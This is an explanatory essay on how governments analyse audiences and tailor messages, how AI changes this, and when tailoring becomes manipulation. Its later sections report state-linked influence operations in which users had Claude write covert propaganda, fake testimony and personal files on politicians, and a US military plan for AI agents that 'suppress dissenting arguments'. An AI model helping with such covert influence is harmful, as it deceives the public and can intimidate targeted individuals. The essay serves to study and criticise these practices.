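# When AI-Tailored Government Messages Become Manipulation

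## What is audience analysis, and what does AI change about it?

Audience analysis means finding out what a group of people knows, believes, wants and fears before addressing it. Governments have good reason to do it, because they need people to file tax returns, boil contaminated water, leave a flood plain or vaccinate their children, and a notice that one household acts on may puzzle or annoy another. Large language models, the AI systems that read and produce text, now let an official study an audience closely at little cost and write a different message for each group or even each person in it. The official can use knowledge of an audience to explain something clearly or to bypass people's judgement, and much of the dispute over AI-tailored government messages is about where the first use becomes the second.

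Segmentation divides a population into groups that will receive different messages. *Communicating ocean and human health connections*, a research agenda for environmental communication, defines these groups as "relatively homogeneous, mutually exclusive", meaning that people in a group share the traits that matter to the campaign and nobody belongs to two groups. Tailoring means changing a message to fit facts about its recipients. The recipients can be a group, as with a leaflet for rural grandparents, or one person, as with a text message to one of those grandparents, though many health researchers use "tailoring" only for individuals and "targeting" for groups.

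Microtargeting uses personal data to choose small groups or individuals and send each a tailored message. *Online Political Microtargeting* describes the political form as monitoring people's online behaviour, sometimes adding other data, and then showing adverts aimed at particular people.

These practices don't always occur together. A doctor who asks a patient what worries her before recommending an injection analyses the audience and tailors the advice without segmenting anyone. A ministry that prints a leaflet in several languages, with different examples for town and country, segments and tailors using only census data. Microtargeting also uses personal data, which people may have given for another purpose, and people outside the target group usually never see the message.

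### From rhetoric to doctrine

Speakers studied their audiences long before anyone kept data on them. Book II of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, describes emotions such as anger and then the characters typical of youth, age, wealth and power. Aristotle says young men are hot-tempered, hopeful and quick to trust, because few people have cheated them yet. The old have often been cheated, so they suspect everyone, add "perhaps" to whatever they say, and care more for what is useful than for what is noble. He concludes that people think well of speeches that reflect their own character, so a speaker who knows the audience's character can fit the speech to it. He also says that hopefulness makes the young "easily cheated", which a swindler could use as readily as an honest adviser.

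Marketers developed segmentation as a formal technique to tell groups of buyers apart, according to *Pandemic lifeworlds*, a study of official Covid-19 communication in England, and health researchers adopted the statistical tools. The usual ones, cluster analysis and latent class analysis, sort people by the pattern of their answers across many questions. Health agencies have often used simpler methods. *The impact of market segmentation and social marketing*, a literature review on preventive health programmes, criticises segments built almost entirely on demographics, since people of the same age and district can have quite different reasons for what they do. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* adds other factors, including social support, social norms, distance and access to resources.

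The U.S. Army's version of audience analysis, called "target audience analysis", has eight steps. They are set out in *Influence Process Activity* (2024), a manual for soldiers who try to change the behaviour of foreign audiences. Soldiers choose the audience, check whether it can do what they want, and identify the conditions behind its current behaviour. They look for its vulnerabilities, estimate how open it is to influence, and work out how to reach it. Then they develop an argument and decide how to measure progress.

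Most of that would suit a clinic's outreach office, except for the vocabulary. The Army defines vulnerabilities as characteristics, motives or conditions "that can be exploited to influence behavior". These include hunger and fear of injury, but also the wish for a better education for one's children. In the ethical debate, a vulnerability is more narrowly a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence in ways they would have reason to reject. A parent's wish for a better education for their children is usually not a vulnerability in this narrower sense.

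This kind of analysis can also lead to actions other than messages. In one of the manual's worked examples, people stay away from the polls because militias have threatened them. The recommendations include more patrols as well as messages about security at voting sites.

### A measles campaign

Suppose a health ministry wants more children vaccinated against measles. It surveys parents whose children have missed a dose and finds three groups.

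Some parents cannot reach a clinic because the nearest one is two hours away by bus, it opens only while they are at work, or they have nobody to mind their other children. When asked about the vaccine, they sound much like parents whose children have had it.

Other parents fear side effects. They can easily get to the clinic, and many of them like the nurses there, but they have heard about a child who fell ill after the injection. They can picture that child far more easily than measles, which most of them have never seen.

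The remaining parents distrust the ministry. Some belong to a community that the state has treated badly, some remember an official who lied to them, and some follow politicians who oppose the government. They doubt a safety figure because it comes from the ministry, though a number of them would take the ministry's advice if they heard it from a relative or a religious leader.

Real parents will not fit these segments so neatly. A mother may live far from the clinic and also dread the injection, and if the segments must be mutually exclusive, the ministry has to assign her to only one. Age, income or postcode would not reliably identify the groups either. For example, parents who fear the vaccine and parents who distrust the ministry may live on the same street.

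### The steps of a campaign

The ministry now has to collect data, form segments, predict how each will respond, write the message variants, deliver them, measure the results and revise. Language models change some of these steps a lot and others very little.

The ministry starts with the data it already holds: the vaccination register, addresses and clinic hours. It can add surveys and commercial data. Andrić and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy*, describe British departments combining their own records on groups such as patients and welfare recipients with commercial data on clicks, shopping and social media activity. A language model adds conversation as a new source. It can interview thousands of parents at once and choose each question based on the last answer. It can also infer things it didn't ask about. *The AI interviewer*, an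 evaluation of models in this role, cites evidence that they can infer personality traits from free-form chat better than earlier methods could. A parent who asks a ministry chatbot about opening times may therefore reveal how anxious she is.

Campaigns used to have few segments because each one needed its own research and leaflet. A model can sort tens of thousands of open-ended survey answers by the reason each parent gives, which is closer to what the ministry wants to know than an age band. Once writing costs almost nothing, the ministry also has little financial reason to stop at three groups, and can shrink a segment to one person.

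Campaigners have relied on focus groups, small pilots and their own hunches to predict how people will respond to a message. They can now also use a simulated audience, which is a language model told to answer as members of a group would. The ministry might describe to the model a parent who distrusts the ministry, give it six drafts and get several hundred simulated reactions the same day. The evidence on how far to trust these reactions is mixed.

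AI most clearly reduces the work of writing the messages. *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, a 2024 opinion article in Scientific American by University of Bristol researchers, describes asking ChatGPT to rephrase public health messages for people high or low in openness to experience, a standard personality trait. One was a real Facebook advert calling for vaccines for everyone. The version for people high in openness invites them to "experience the extraordinary" and join a global movement, while the version for people low in openness recommends "the traditional approach" and mentions protecting the family. Whether such matching makes messages more persuasive is a separate question. A ministry that tailors a message to three groups, ten languages and five age bands needs 150 versions, more than a press office is likely to write by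 hand. A model can draft them in minutes, but checking them still takes a lot of work, since any of them may contain a wrong dose interval or a promise that nobody at the ministry approved.

Delivery once meant choosing a channel for a finished text, such as a letter, a radio slot, or a targeted advert of the kind British departments have bought since at least 2015. A model can instead hold a live conversation and adapt to the person's replies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) analyses ten strategies that models use in political conversations, including asking personalising questions and tailoring messages. In such a conversation, data collection, writing and delivery happen within a few minutes of each other. Officials have no final text to approve beforehand, only the instructions to the model and, afterwards, a log of the conversation.

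AI has changed measurement least. The sound way to learn whether a message works is still to send it to some parents at random, send others a different message or none, and compare the groups' vaccination rates. AI doesn't shorten the wait for those results. Clicks and friendly replies arrive sooner, so it is tempting to count them instead. With more variants, each message also reaches fewer parents, so the ministry learns less about each one.

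Agencies used to revise their messages between campaigns. Software can now drop the weak variants overnight and have a model write replacements in the style of the strong ones. If the software selects messages only by how many bookings they produce, the messages will drift towards whatever produces bookings, and this can happen without anyone asking why a particular wording worked.

### How accurate are simulated audiences?

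The best evidence in their favour is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would after reading each version of the text, and took the difference in answers between versions as the predicted effect. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and human forecasters did no better.

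That is close enough to be useful. But the economist Steve Bickley, discussing the later version of the study published in *Nature*, points out that although GPT-4 ranked messages well, it predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. A ministry could therefore use such a tool to throw out its weakest drafts, but not to forecast how many more children will turn up. Bickley also notes that a model which refuses to write anti-vaccination posts might still help someone pick the most damaging ones from a pile.

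Tailoring a campaign, though, requires knowing which message suits which people, not just the average effect across Americans. Simulation looks weaker at predicting this. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a case where one factor's effect depends on another, such as when a wording works for fearful parents but not for distrustful ones.

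Some researchers have tried to close the gap by simulating particular individuals. One project built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, and the agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later, a result summarised in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this idea much more broadly. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model all of that person's answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins.

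Across the outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with their humans' answers at an average of about 0.20. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, simulated people built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629, so a score that sounds high may mean little. The correlation was 0.145 when the simulations used demographics alone, so the hundreds of extra answers helped only slightly in ranking people against one another. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results much.

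The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate politics. They were more trusting of others than the people they simulated, and they found online targeting less intrusive. A ministry that asked a simulated public whether it minded being profiled would probably underestimate the objections. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a related finding from commerce, that simulated customers voice half the resistance of real people who did not buy. A simulation of parents who distrust the ministry needs, above all, to represent their resistance accurately.

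Simulation can also distort the segments themselves. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. An analyst using such data would think the groups were more distinct than they are, and would see more reason to write each one a separate message than the facts justify.

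A simulated audience can match a real survey and still be wrong about how messages affect people. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. They had three models answer as each participant. The models came about as close to people's answers as ordinary regressions did, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, against 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the untreated participants' answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine comparisons. The three models were small and are now dated, so stronger ones may well have smaller errors, but matching a survey still would not show that their effect estimates are accurate.

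The errors were largest for what people did rather than what they believed. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and climate-friendly action were barely correlated (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, and 0.75 under one style of prompt. If the model also overstates the link between belief and action for vaccination, it will predict that convinced parents will get their children vaccinated. It would make that prediction even for the families two hours from a clinic. They were already convinced, and no message can get them vaccinated without a bus or a later closing time.

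## How have governments used tailored messages?

Public bodies were sending narrowly targeted messages years before language models could write them, and many of the best-documented examples are British. Some of these were open campaigns that gave useful advice. Elsewhere, officials or people working for them have hidden behind invented journalists and borrowed organisations. Ten cases compare as follows, roughly from the most open to the most hidden:

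| Case | Run by a state? | Used a language model? | Tailored by | Source visible to the audience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated US weather warnings | Yes | AI translation | Language | Yes |
| UK knife-crime messages in chicken shops | Yes | None reported | Place and age | Yes |
| UK warnings to people seeking cyberattacks | Yes | None reported | Search terms, age, interest in gaming | Apparently |
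| UK fire-safety tips for candle buyers | Yes | None reported | Recent purchases | Not known |
| UK adverts against Channel crossings | Yes | None reported | Language, location, interests | Not known |
| SuperSisters, a UK lifestyle site | State-funded, privately run | None reported | Religion, sex, age | Funding not made clear |
| System sought by US special operations | Yes, if built | Yes, if built | Groups and individuals | Not stated |
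| Iranian propaganda operations | Yes | Yes | Language and invented voice | No |
| UAE-linked operation | Linked to officials | Yes | Files on individuals, use unclear | No |
| Malaysian election platform | No, commercial | Yes | Constituency | No |

### Candles, cyberattacks and chicken boxes

For *Influence government* (2022), Collier, Flynn and colleagues gathered 154 public documents on how British public bodies use targeted advertising, including official training material, contractors' websites and accounts of 30 campaigns. Some communications teams used records of fire-service call-outs to help choose their audiences. The documents mostly describe successes, but these claims call for some skepticism because few agencies publicise their failures and contractors want more work.

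In one example, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used purchasing data to find people who had recently bought candles and sent fire-safety adverts to their smart speakers. Hitchcock (2021), in *Study finds government using personal data to target messages*, traces this account to a training podcast from the Government Communication Service, the professional body for official communicators. The evidence is therefore officials' own description of the campaign, presented to other officials as good practice, with no figures for how many people heard the adverts or whether house fires fell. The advice is hard to object to, and it is more useful to people with candles at home than to most. But they may be bothered that the Home Office used purchase records they had given to a shop.

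The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, wanted to stop young people buying denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or another gamer's connection with traffic until it fails, and sites called booters sell them. Professional Security reports that from late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google adverts aimed at young men in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned that the services were illegal and that the agency would act against buyers. Collier and colleagues say the intended audience was 14- to 20-year-olds interested in gaming.

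Some of the data came from police visits to young people whose online activity suggested an interest in cybercrime. Officers were already making these visits, and learned from them how people got drawn in. The agency and its behavioural psychologists used that knowledge to develop the adverts over six months. They tied the adverts to hashtags for gaming conventions, paid for articles on gaming websites and made videos for YouTube.

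This campaign has the best evidence of an effect among the British examples. Purchases of attacks stopped growing in the UK while it ran but kept rising sharply in comparable countries. Nobody assigned people at random to see the adverts, so something else particular to Britain may have contributed, though arresting and sentencing key players in the market had little lasting effect. Targeting was also unusually easy, because someone who searches online for an illegal service has already revealed what they are considering, so the agency didn't have to guess it from their hobbies. The National Crime Agency has since described running similar search adverts with the FBI and the Dutch police.

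In 2019 the Home Office used takeaway chicken boxes to discourage young people from carrying knives. The Home Office's *Special #knifefree chicken boxes launched across the country* reports that the ministry sent more than 321,000 boxes to over 210 chicken shops in England and Wales, after a trial in 15 branches of one chain. Each box had true stories printed inside about young people who had taken up boxing or music instead of carrying a knife. The ministry wanted to change attitudes among people aged 10 to 21, particularly the belief that carrying a knife makes a person safer.

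The government ran this campaign openly and drew fierce criticism. Police Professional's *Government criticised for ‘racist or stupid’ anti-knife branding in chicken shops* quotes politicians including Diane Abbott, then the opposition's spokeswoman on home affairs, who wrote that the ministry should invest in communities and "not demonise them". The ministry had described its audience only by age, while Collier and colleagues describe it as young black Londoners. The boxes required no personal data because the ministry had chosen only a type of shop, but critics objected to what that choice implied about the customers.

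The same campaign bought targeted online adverts, which attracted much less criticism. Collier and colleagues see this as a general problem, because journalists and opponents can pick up a chicken box and argue about it, but usually only the chosen audience sees a targeted advert.

### Adverts that only their audience sees

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reduced that problem by keeping a searchable library of political and government adverts. Collier, Stewart and colleagues, in *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile*, used the library to study 15,325 adverts from 363 British public-sector advertisers. Many of the adverts were ordinary notices aimed at an age group or a district. One told people in poor-quality social housing that they could complain about their landlord. The housing department aimed it at unemployed parents who looked at do-it-yourself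 content, possibly because it assumed their homes needed repairs.

Two local councils used the adverts to promote Covid-19 vaccination, with different messages for audiences that were probably similar. Luton showed interviews with cricketers who had taken the vaccine. Hackney, in London, had a local doctor explain how scientists had produced it so quickly. Hackney's advert would suit the parents in the measles example who fear side effects, because it answers a question a worried person might well ask. Luton's advert relies more on the cricketers' appeal.

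Both councils wanted to reach Muslims, but Meta does not let advertisers select people by religion or ethnicity. Public bodies got around this by combining permitted categories into what Collier and colleagues call "patchwork profiles". When the east London council of Tower Hamlets invited residents to an event about hate crime, it targeted people interested in Quran reading, hijab fashion and Islamic charities, and people especially active online during Ramadan. It excluded people interested in drinking, gambling or certain American conservative commentators. The council presumably meant to help, but its profile would probably have left out Muslims who drink, who are as likely as other Muslims to suffer hate crime.

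The state can also supply its own data to target adverts. In March 2021 the government ran recruitment adverts for the intelligence services, featuring mainly young black people, for one day. It targeted universities and small postcode areas, and when the researchers compared some of those postcodes with census maps, the postcodes matched neighbourhoods with large black populations. Many people would support recruiting more widely, but the method let the government select by ethnicity on a platform that had no such option. The European Commission used similar stand-ins for people's beliefs when it advertised one of its legislative proposals on X in 2023.

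The most elaborate campaign in the study was the Home Office's attempt to deter refugees in France and Belgium from crossing the Channel in small boats. It sent adverts about the danger of the journey and the prospect of detention to more than 600 audience segments in a range of languages. One segment combined interests such as the Afghan, Iraqi and Eritrean football teams with the categories "away from family" and "away from hometown". The Home Office may have used those categories only to find migrants, since the adverts dealt with danger and detention rather than loneliness, but the categories still describe people at a low point in their lives.

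The selection was also clumsy. Another segment, for Arabic speakers who had recently been in Brussels, reached people in Oman and Bangladesh, presumably tourists and business travellers returning home. Meta blocked or removed many of the state campaigns in the dataset, including this one, often because the advertisers had not declared them as political. Collier and colleagues found little to no evidence that the communications they studied produced their intended effects.

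These adverts didn't need a language model, and Collier and colleagues report no use of one. Meta's software did help decide who saw them, because it shifts adverts towards people who seem likely to respond. This works better for a shop, which can sell to anyone, than for a ministry trying to reach one particular group.

### A lifestyle site with Home Office money

SuperSisters was a website and Instagram page for young Muslim women, with posts on wellness, beauty, entertainment and politics. It began in 2015, after the east London schoolgirl Shamima Begum left to join Islamic State. The purposes of its parent company, J-Go, included opposing extremism. From 2018 J-Go received a grant from Building a Stronger Britain Together, a Home Office programme against extremism. The list of grant recipients named J-Go but not SuperSisters, according to BBC News' *Muslim website defends Home Office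 funding*, so a reader could easily have missed the site's connection to the programme.

Religion News Service's *Website aimed at British Muslim women funded by UK anti-extremism program* (2019) reports that staff and readers were angry when they learned of the grant. A former social media manager said she had left after finding out. J-Go replied that it told every candidate it interviewed about the grant. The site apologised for not being more open but said the Home Office had no creative control. The ministry called its programme "open and transparent".

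If J-Go's account is right, the state paid for the site without writing it. The Home Office had previously gone further when its communications unit covertly produced a supposedly grassroots campaign urging Muslim women to stand up to terrorism, according to Statewatch's *UK 'grassroots' anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office*. Both are source concealment, which means hiding who is behind a message. The second is more serious because readers would have mistaken the government's own words for their neighbours'.

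Nobody involved has shown that SuperSisters kept anyone away from extremism, and the visible result was the anger. Collier and colleagues warn that discoveries like this can damage the state's standing in communities it has already neglected or harmed. More parents in those communities would then distrust a health ministry that later wants them to vaccinate their children.

### An AI system for influence abroad

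Governments also use AI in ways that raise few of these worries. The US National Weather Service has used it since 2023 to translate forecasts and warnings into languages such as Spanish and Chinese. In this very simple form of tailoring, the agency uses one fact about its readers, the language they read, and gives everyone the same information under its own name.

In *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”*, the journalist Biddle (2025) describes a list of technology that the U.S. Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's elite units, hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes a system of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, "to increase the scale of influence operations". An influence operation is an organised campaign to change a population's views or behaviour, often with its source concealed.

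The command wants software that collects material from the internet, analyses the situation and replies with messages that serve the command's objectives. It should "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce citable sources for friendly arguments. The command also wants access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit its messages, so that it can write more targeted messages to influence those particular people or groups. The system would use what it learns about critics to win or end arguments, rather than to fix problems, as a ministry could by improving its clinics or correcting its figures after learning why parents distrust it.

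Planners would rehearse campaigns on simulated audiences, starting with replicas of individuals and groups and eventually moving to "comprehensive models of entire societies". Digital twins predicted real Americans' answers badly, and a model of a less-studied foreign society would probably mislead planners more. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, makes a similar point to Biddle, that officers trying to understand an unfamiliar country may rely on an AI that tells them what they want to hear.

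The command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, confirmed that it was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that Defense Department rules require human oversight and decision-making, and that the command's online influence work follows American law and policy and does not target the American public. These safeguards offer less to foreign audiences, because human oversight means that an officer approves a campaign but does not ensure that its readers can know who is addressing them. The protection for Americans is also uncertain in practice, because a post written for one country can easily reach another.

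Specialists Biddle interviewed disagreed about whether such a system is justified. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said China and Russia already run AI-enabled influence campaigns, and countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, answered that the same tools serve attack and defence, so the United States could use them exactly as its adversaries do. Andrew Lohn, formerly of the National Security Council, thought it depended on the target, and said he would worry less about misleading foreign soldiers over the time and place of a raid. The command has talked about whole societies, a much broader target than the soldiers in Lohn's example.

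The US Defense Department secretly ran social media accounts to undermine civilians' confidence in the Chinese Covid-19 vaccine Sinovac, according to a 2024 Reuters investigation recounted by Biddle. The department feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China. The accounts called the vaccine fake, though the World Health Organization had judged it safe and effective. People who believed the posts had a reason to refuse a vaccine that could have protected them.

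All of this makes the 2025 document more alarming, but it is a list of things to buy and doesn't show that anyone has built or used the system. Interest has continued elsewhere in the Pentagon. In May 2026 its Strategic Capabilities Office invited companies to an event on detecting and countering adversaries' information operations, according to the procurement site Govly (2026). The office also asked about messaging tools and population models, which would be useful for more than defence.

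### State-linked operations that used Claude

The hidden operations below come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had an unusual view of these campaigns because it could see users planning and writing them. It knows much less about what happened after the material left its service, and it has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. The report rates each operation on a six-step scale of how far the content spread. The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement.

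Three of the accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian state institutions: a cultural organisation under the culture ministry, a provincial Islamic propaganda office in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They described their work as "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", aimed at opinion in Iran and abroad. They had Claude rewrite government intelligence bulletins for different audiences in six languages, including Farsi, Arabic, Urdu and Spanish, and planned to expand to 20 languages. They also used Claude for other campaign work, such as writing manuals and timetables and compiling lists of people to target.

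The messages were tailored by language and by the invented speaker of each version, though Anthropic does not describe messages for individual readers. Concealment was part of the plan. The user at the cultural organisation wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread. Some posts attributed false claims to Western research institutes during Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, and others attacked the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority. Anthropic placed the operations in the third category of its scale after finding the content on several platforms and on channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

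A Russian operation in the Central African Republic spread further, to the fourth category, because a local FM station broadcast its stories. A Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, had Claude work pro-Russian and anti-French points into the stories, which the station aired as if its own journalists had written them. Anthropic describes the operation as directed by the Russian state.

The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates focused more on individuals. Anthropic connects the operation's only user to UAE government officials with high confidence. The user mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, but also aimed to discredit United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also wrote testimony on Sudan for two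 people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent voices, and made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE.

Claude helped the user compile detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Lobbyists study politicians too, and such files could serve to persuade, embarrass or intimidate. Anthropic describes no message that the user tailored from the files, so this case includes plenty of audience analysis but no confirmed tailoring to individuals. The operation's effect is also unclear. In a summary of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered at a live session of the council, but in its detailed account it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic placed the operation in the third category.

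The Malaysian case has the clearest tailoring but the weakest connection to a government. Anthropic links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to an election platform built with Claude. The company presented the platform as a defence against disinformation. The platform combined census figures, election data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, and looked for local divisions over race, religion and royalty.

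The platform also had about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site, and its operators invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. One request was for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not say that he or his office made it. The company's own dashboards showed large audiences, including millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not check these figures. Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread into real communities, and rated the operation in the second category.

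The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it won one. As far as is known, this was a private business trying to sell to a state, not a state operation.

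## What makes an influence manipulative?

Most of the hidden operations relied on lies, so we can object to them without a theory of manipulation. Truthful messages are harder to judge. The Home Office's candle adverts gave good advice and its Channel adverts warned of a real danger, yet someone who received one could still feel manipulated. Whether that complaint is fair depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. They also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. That is a separate question, since two people can agree that a nurse manipulated a patient and still disagree about whether she should have.

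### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Philosophers usually take persuading people to mean giving them reasons they can weigh for themselves. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) also counts open incentives as persuasion. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer customers shop in the evenings. She also persuades them if she offers overtime pay, because they understand the offer and can turn it down. If she holds a gun to their heads, she coerces them, because she has left them only one acceptable option.

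Coercion takes away choices, but it depends on the victim's ability to reason, since a threat works only on someone who understands it. Manipulation usually leaves the options alone and interferes with how the person chooses among them. Susser and colleagues write that people feel used after coercion and played after manipulation.

Manipulators often deceive people by giving them false beliefs, but they can also manipulate people with true statements. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a doctor who has decided not to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who badly wants it. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than the equally true fact that 90% do, and she "refuses" it.

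Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is too broad. Wearing a suit to a job interview would count, because one day's clothes give an employer little evidence of what the applicant is usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey last revised in March 2026, uses examples like this to show why a narrower definition is needed.

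Four messages from the measles campaign make useful tests:

- The ministry runs an advert showing a child in intensive care with measles. The pictures are real and every statement is true, but the advert is frightening.
- A nurse tells a hesitant father what a devoted parent he is. Both of them know she is flattering him so that he will book.
- The clinic makes an appointment for every child who has missed a dose, and parents who don't want it can cancel by text.
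- Officials send parents a sound argument about the risk of an outbreak. They chose it only because it produced the most bookings in a trial, and they would have sent a bad argument if that had worked better.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

Gorin describes and rejects a view that many philosophers have held, that manipulation "necessarily either bypasses or subverts the rational capacities" of its target. People use these capacities to check their beliefs, weigh options against their values and act on what they conclude. The view is attractive because rational persuasion seems respectable precisely when it engages these capacities, so it is natural to suppose that manipulation must avoid or damage them.

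Strictly speaking, an influence bypasses reason if the target's reasoning plays no part in the result. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, but very little real manipulation does. Gorin describes a politician with no religious belief who quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The politician needs those voters to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them. Of the four test messages, only the default appointment comes close to bypassing reason, since some parents will turn up without having thought about it.

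A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulative, would cover too much. It would include the frightening advert even if the advert only made a real danger vivid, and it would include asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour. Defenders can plausibly reply that emotions are part of good reasoning, but they then have to explain which emotional appeals are the bad ones, which was the purpose of the definition.

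The idea that manipulation subverts reason is more promising. In another of Gorin's examples, officials want a law that will strengthen their hold on power, so they frighten the public through a compliant media before proposing it as a security measure. Fearful citizens give safety too much weight and barely examine the bill. The measles advert would be similar if it left parents too panicked to compare the risks. But for parents who can picture a bad reaction to the vaccine far more easily than measles, the advert might correct an existing distortion.

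Gorin's main objection is that people can reason perfectly well while someone manipulates them. He imagines a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on it, so she finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. Then she pushes through climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were the right ones, so that they had good reasons and acted on them.

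In a second case, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months and until then builds her trust with honest advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later found the plan in his diary, she would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was true and useful.

A defender of the older view could answer that Green's voters and the trusting friend lacked an important fact, what the other person was trying to do, and that keeping them ignorant of it is a way of subverting reason. I think that reply has some force, but it changes the complaint from damaged reasoning to concealment.

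### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Those ideals are that a belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation.

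The definition extends the ordinary idea of lying. A liar tries to give someone a belief that the liar thinks is false, and a manipulator may likewise try to produce guilt or suspicion that the manipulator thinks is unwarranted. Iago does both to Othello. The definition uses the influencer's own view of the ideals, so a person who sincerely spreads an exaggerated fear is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which spreading the fear is manipulative only if the fear is actually excessive.

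On Noggle's version, the measles advert is manipulative if the officials privately think the pictures will terrify parents out of all proportion to the danger, but not if they believe the fear matches the danger. The sound argument is not manipulative, whatever the officials' motives, because it gives parents a true belief for a good reason. The default appointment probably isn't either, since a parent who keeps it need not believe or feel anything inappropriate.

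The faulty belief is harder to find in open flattery, because the father knows exactly what the nurse is doing and may not believe a word of it. He may just feel that refusing would be rude. Klenk makes the same objection in *Interpersonal Manipulation* with a nastier kind of pressure, such as a husband telling his wife to eat the food he cooked or he will hurt himself. That looks like manipulation, but her fear may be entirely reasonable.

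According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle responds in a 2025 book by widening the definition. Manipulation now means influencing people by inducing a mistake, which can be a choice that goes against their own better judgement. The nurse would be manipulating the father if he booked to please her while still thinking he shouldn't. This covers many cases of pressure, but perhaps not all. Someone who gives in to nagging may have sensibly decided to avoid an evening of arguing, and so made no mistake.

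### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They say it usually works by exploiting a weakness and is worse when it targets an individual, but they consider only hiddenness strictly necessary. An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it, or if it undermines the assumptions people normally rely on to work out who is influencing them and why.

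Susser and colleagues defend this view with two stories about a woman who loves martinis but should not drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in. In the other, friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, without telling her why, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, even though they led her to the better decision, because she could not take a plan she knew nothing about into account when deciding, as she could with the martini drinkers' efforts.

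The frightening advert therefore passes if it carries the ministry's name, because anyone can see that the ministry wants children vaccinated and is using fear to persuade parents. Open flattery also passes. The default appointment passes if the letter explains that the clinic booked it automatically and that parents can cancel, but not if the letter lets parents assume the appointment is compulsory. The sound argument is acceptable under the ministry's letterhead but manipulative if it arrives through a supposedly independent parents' page, because that conceals its source.

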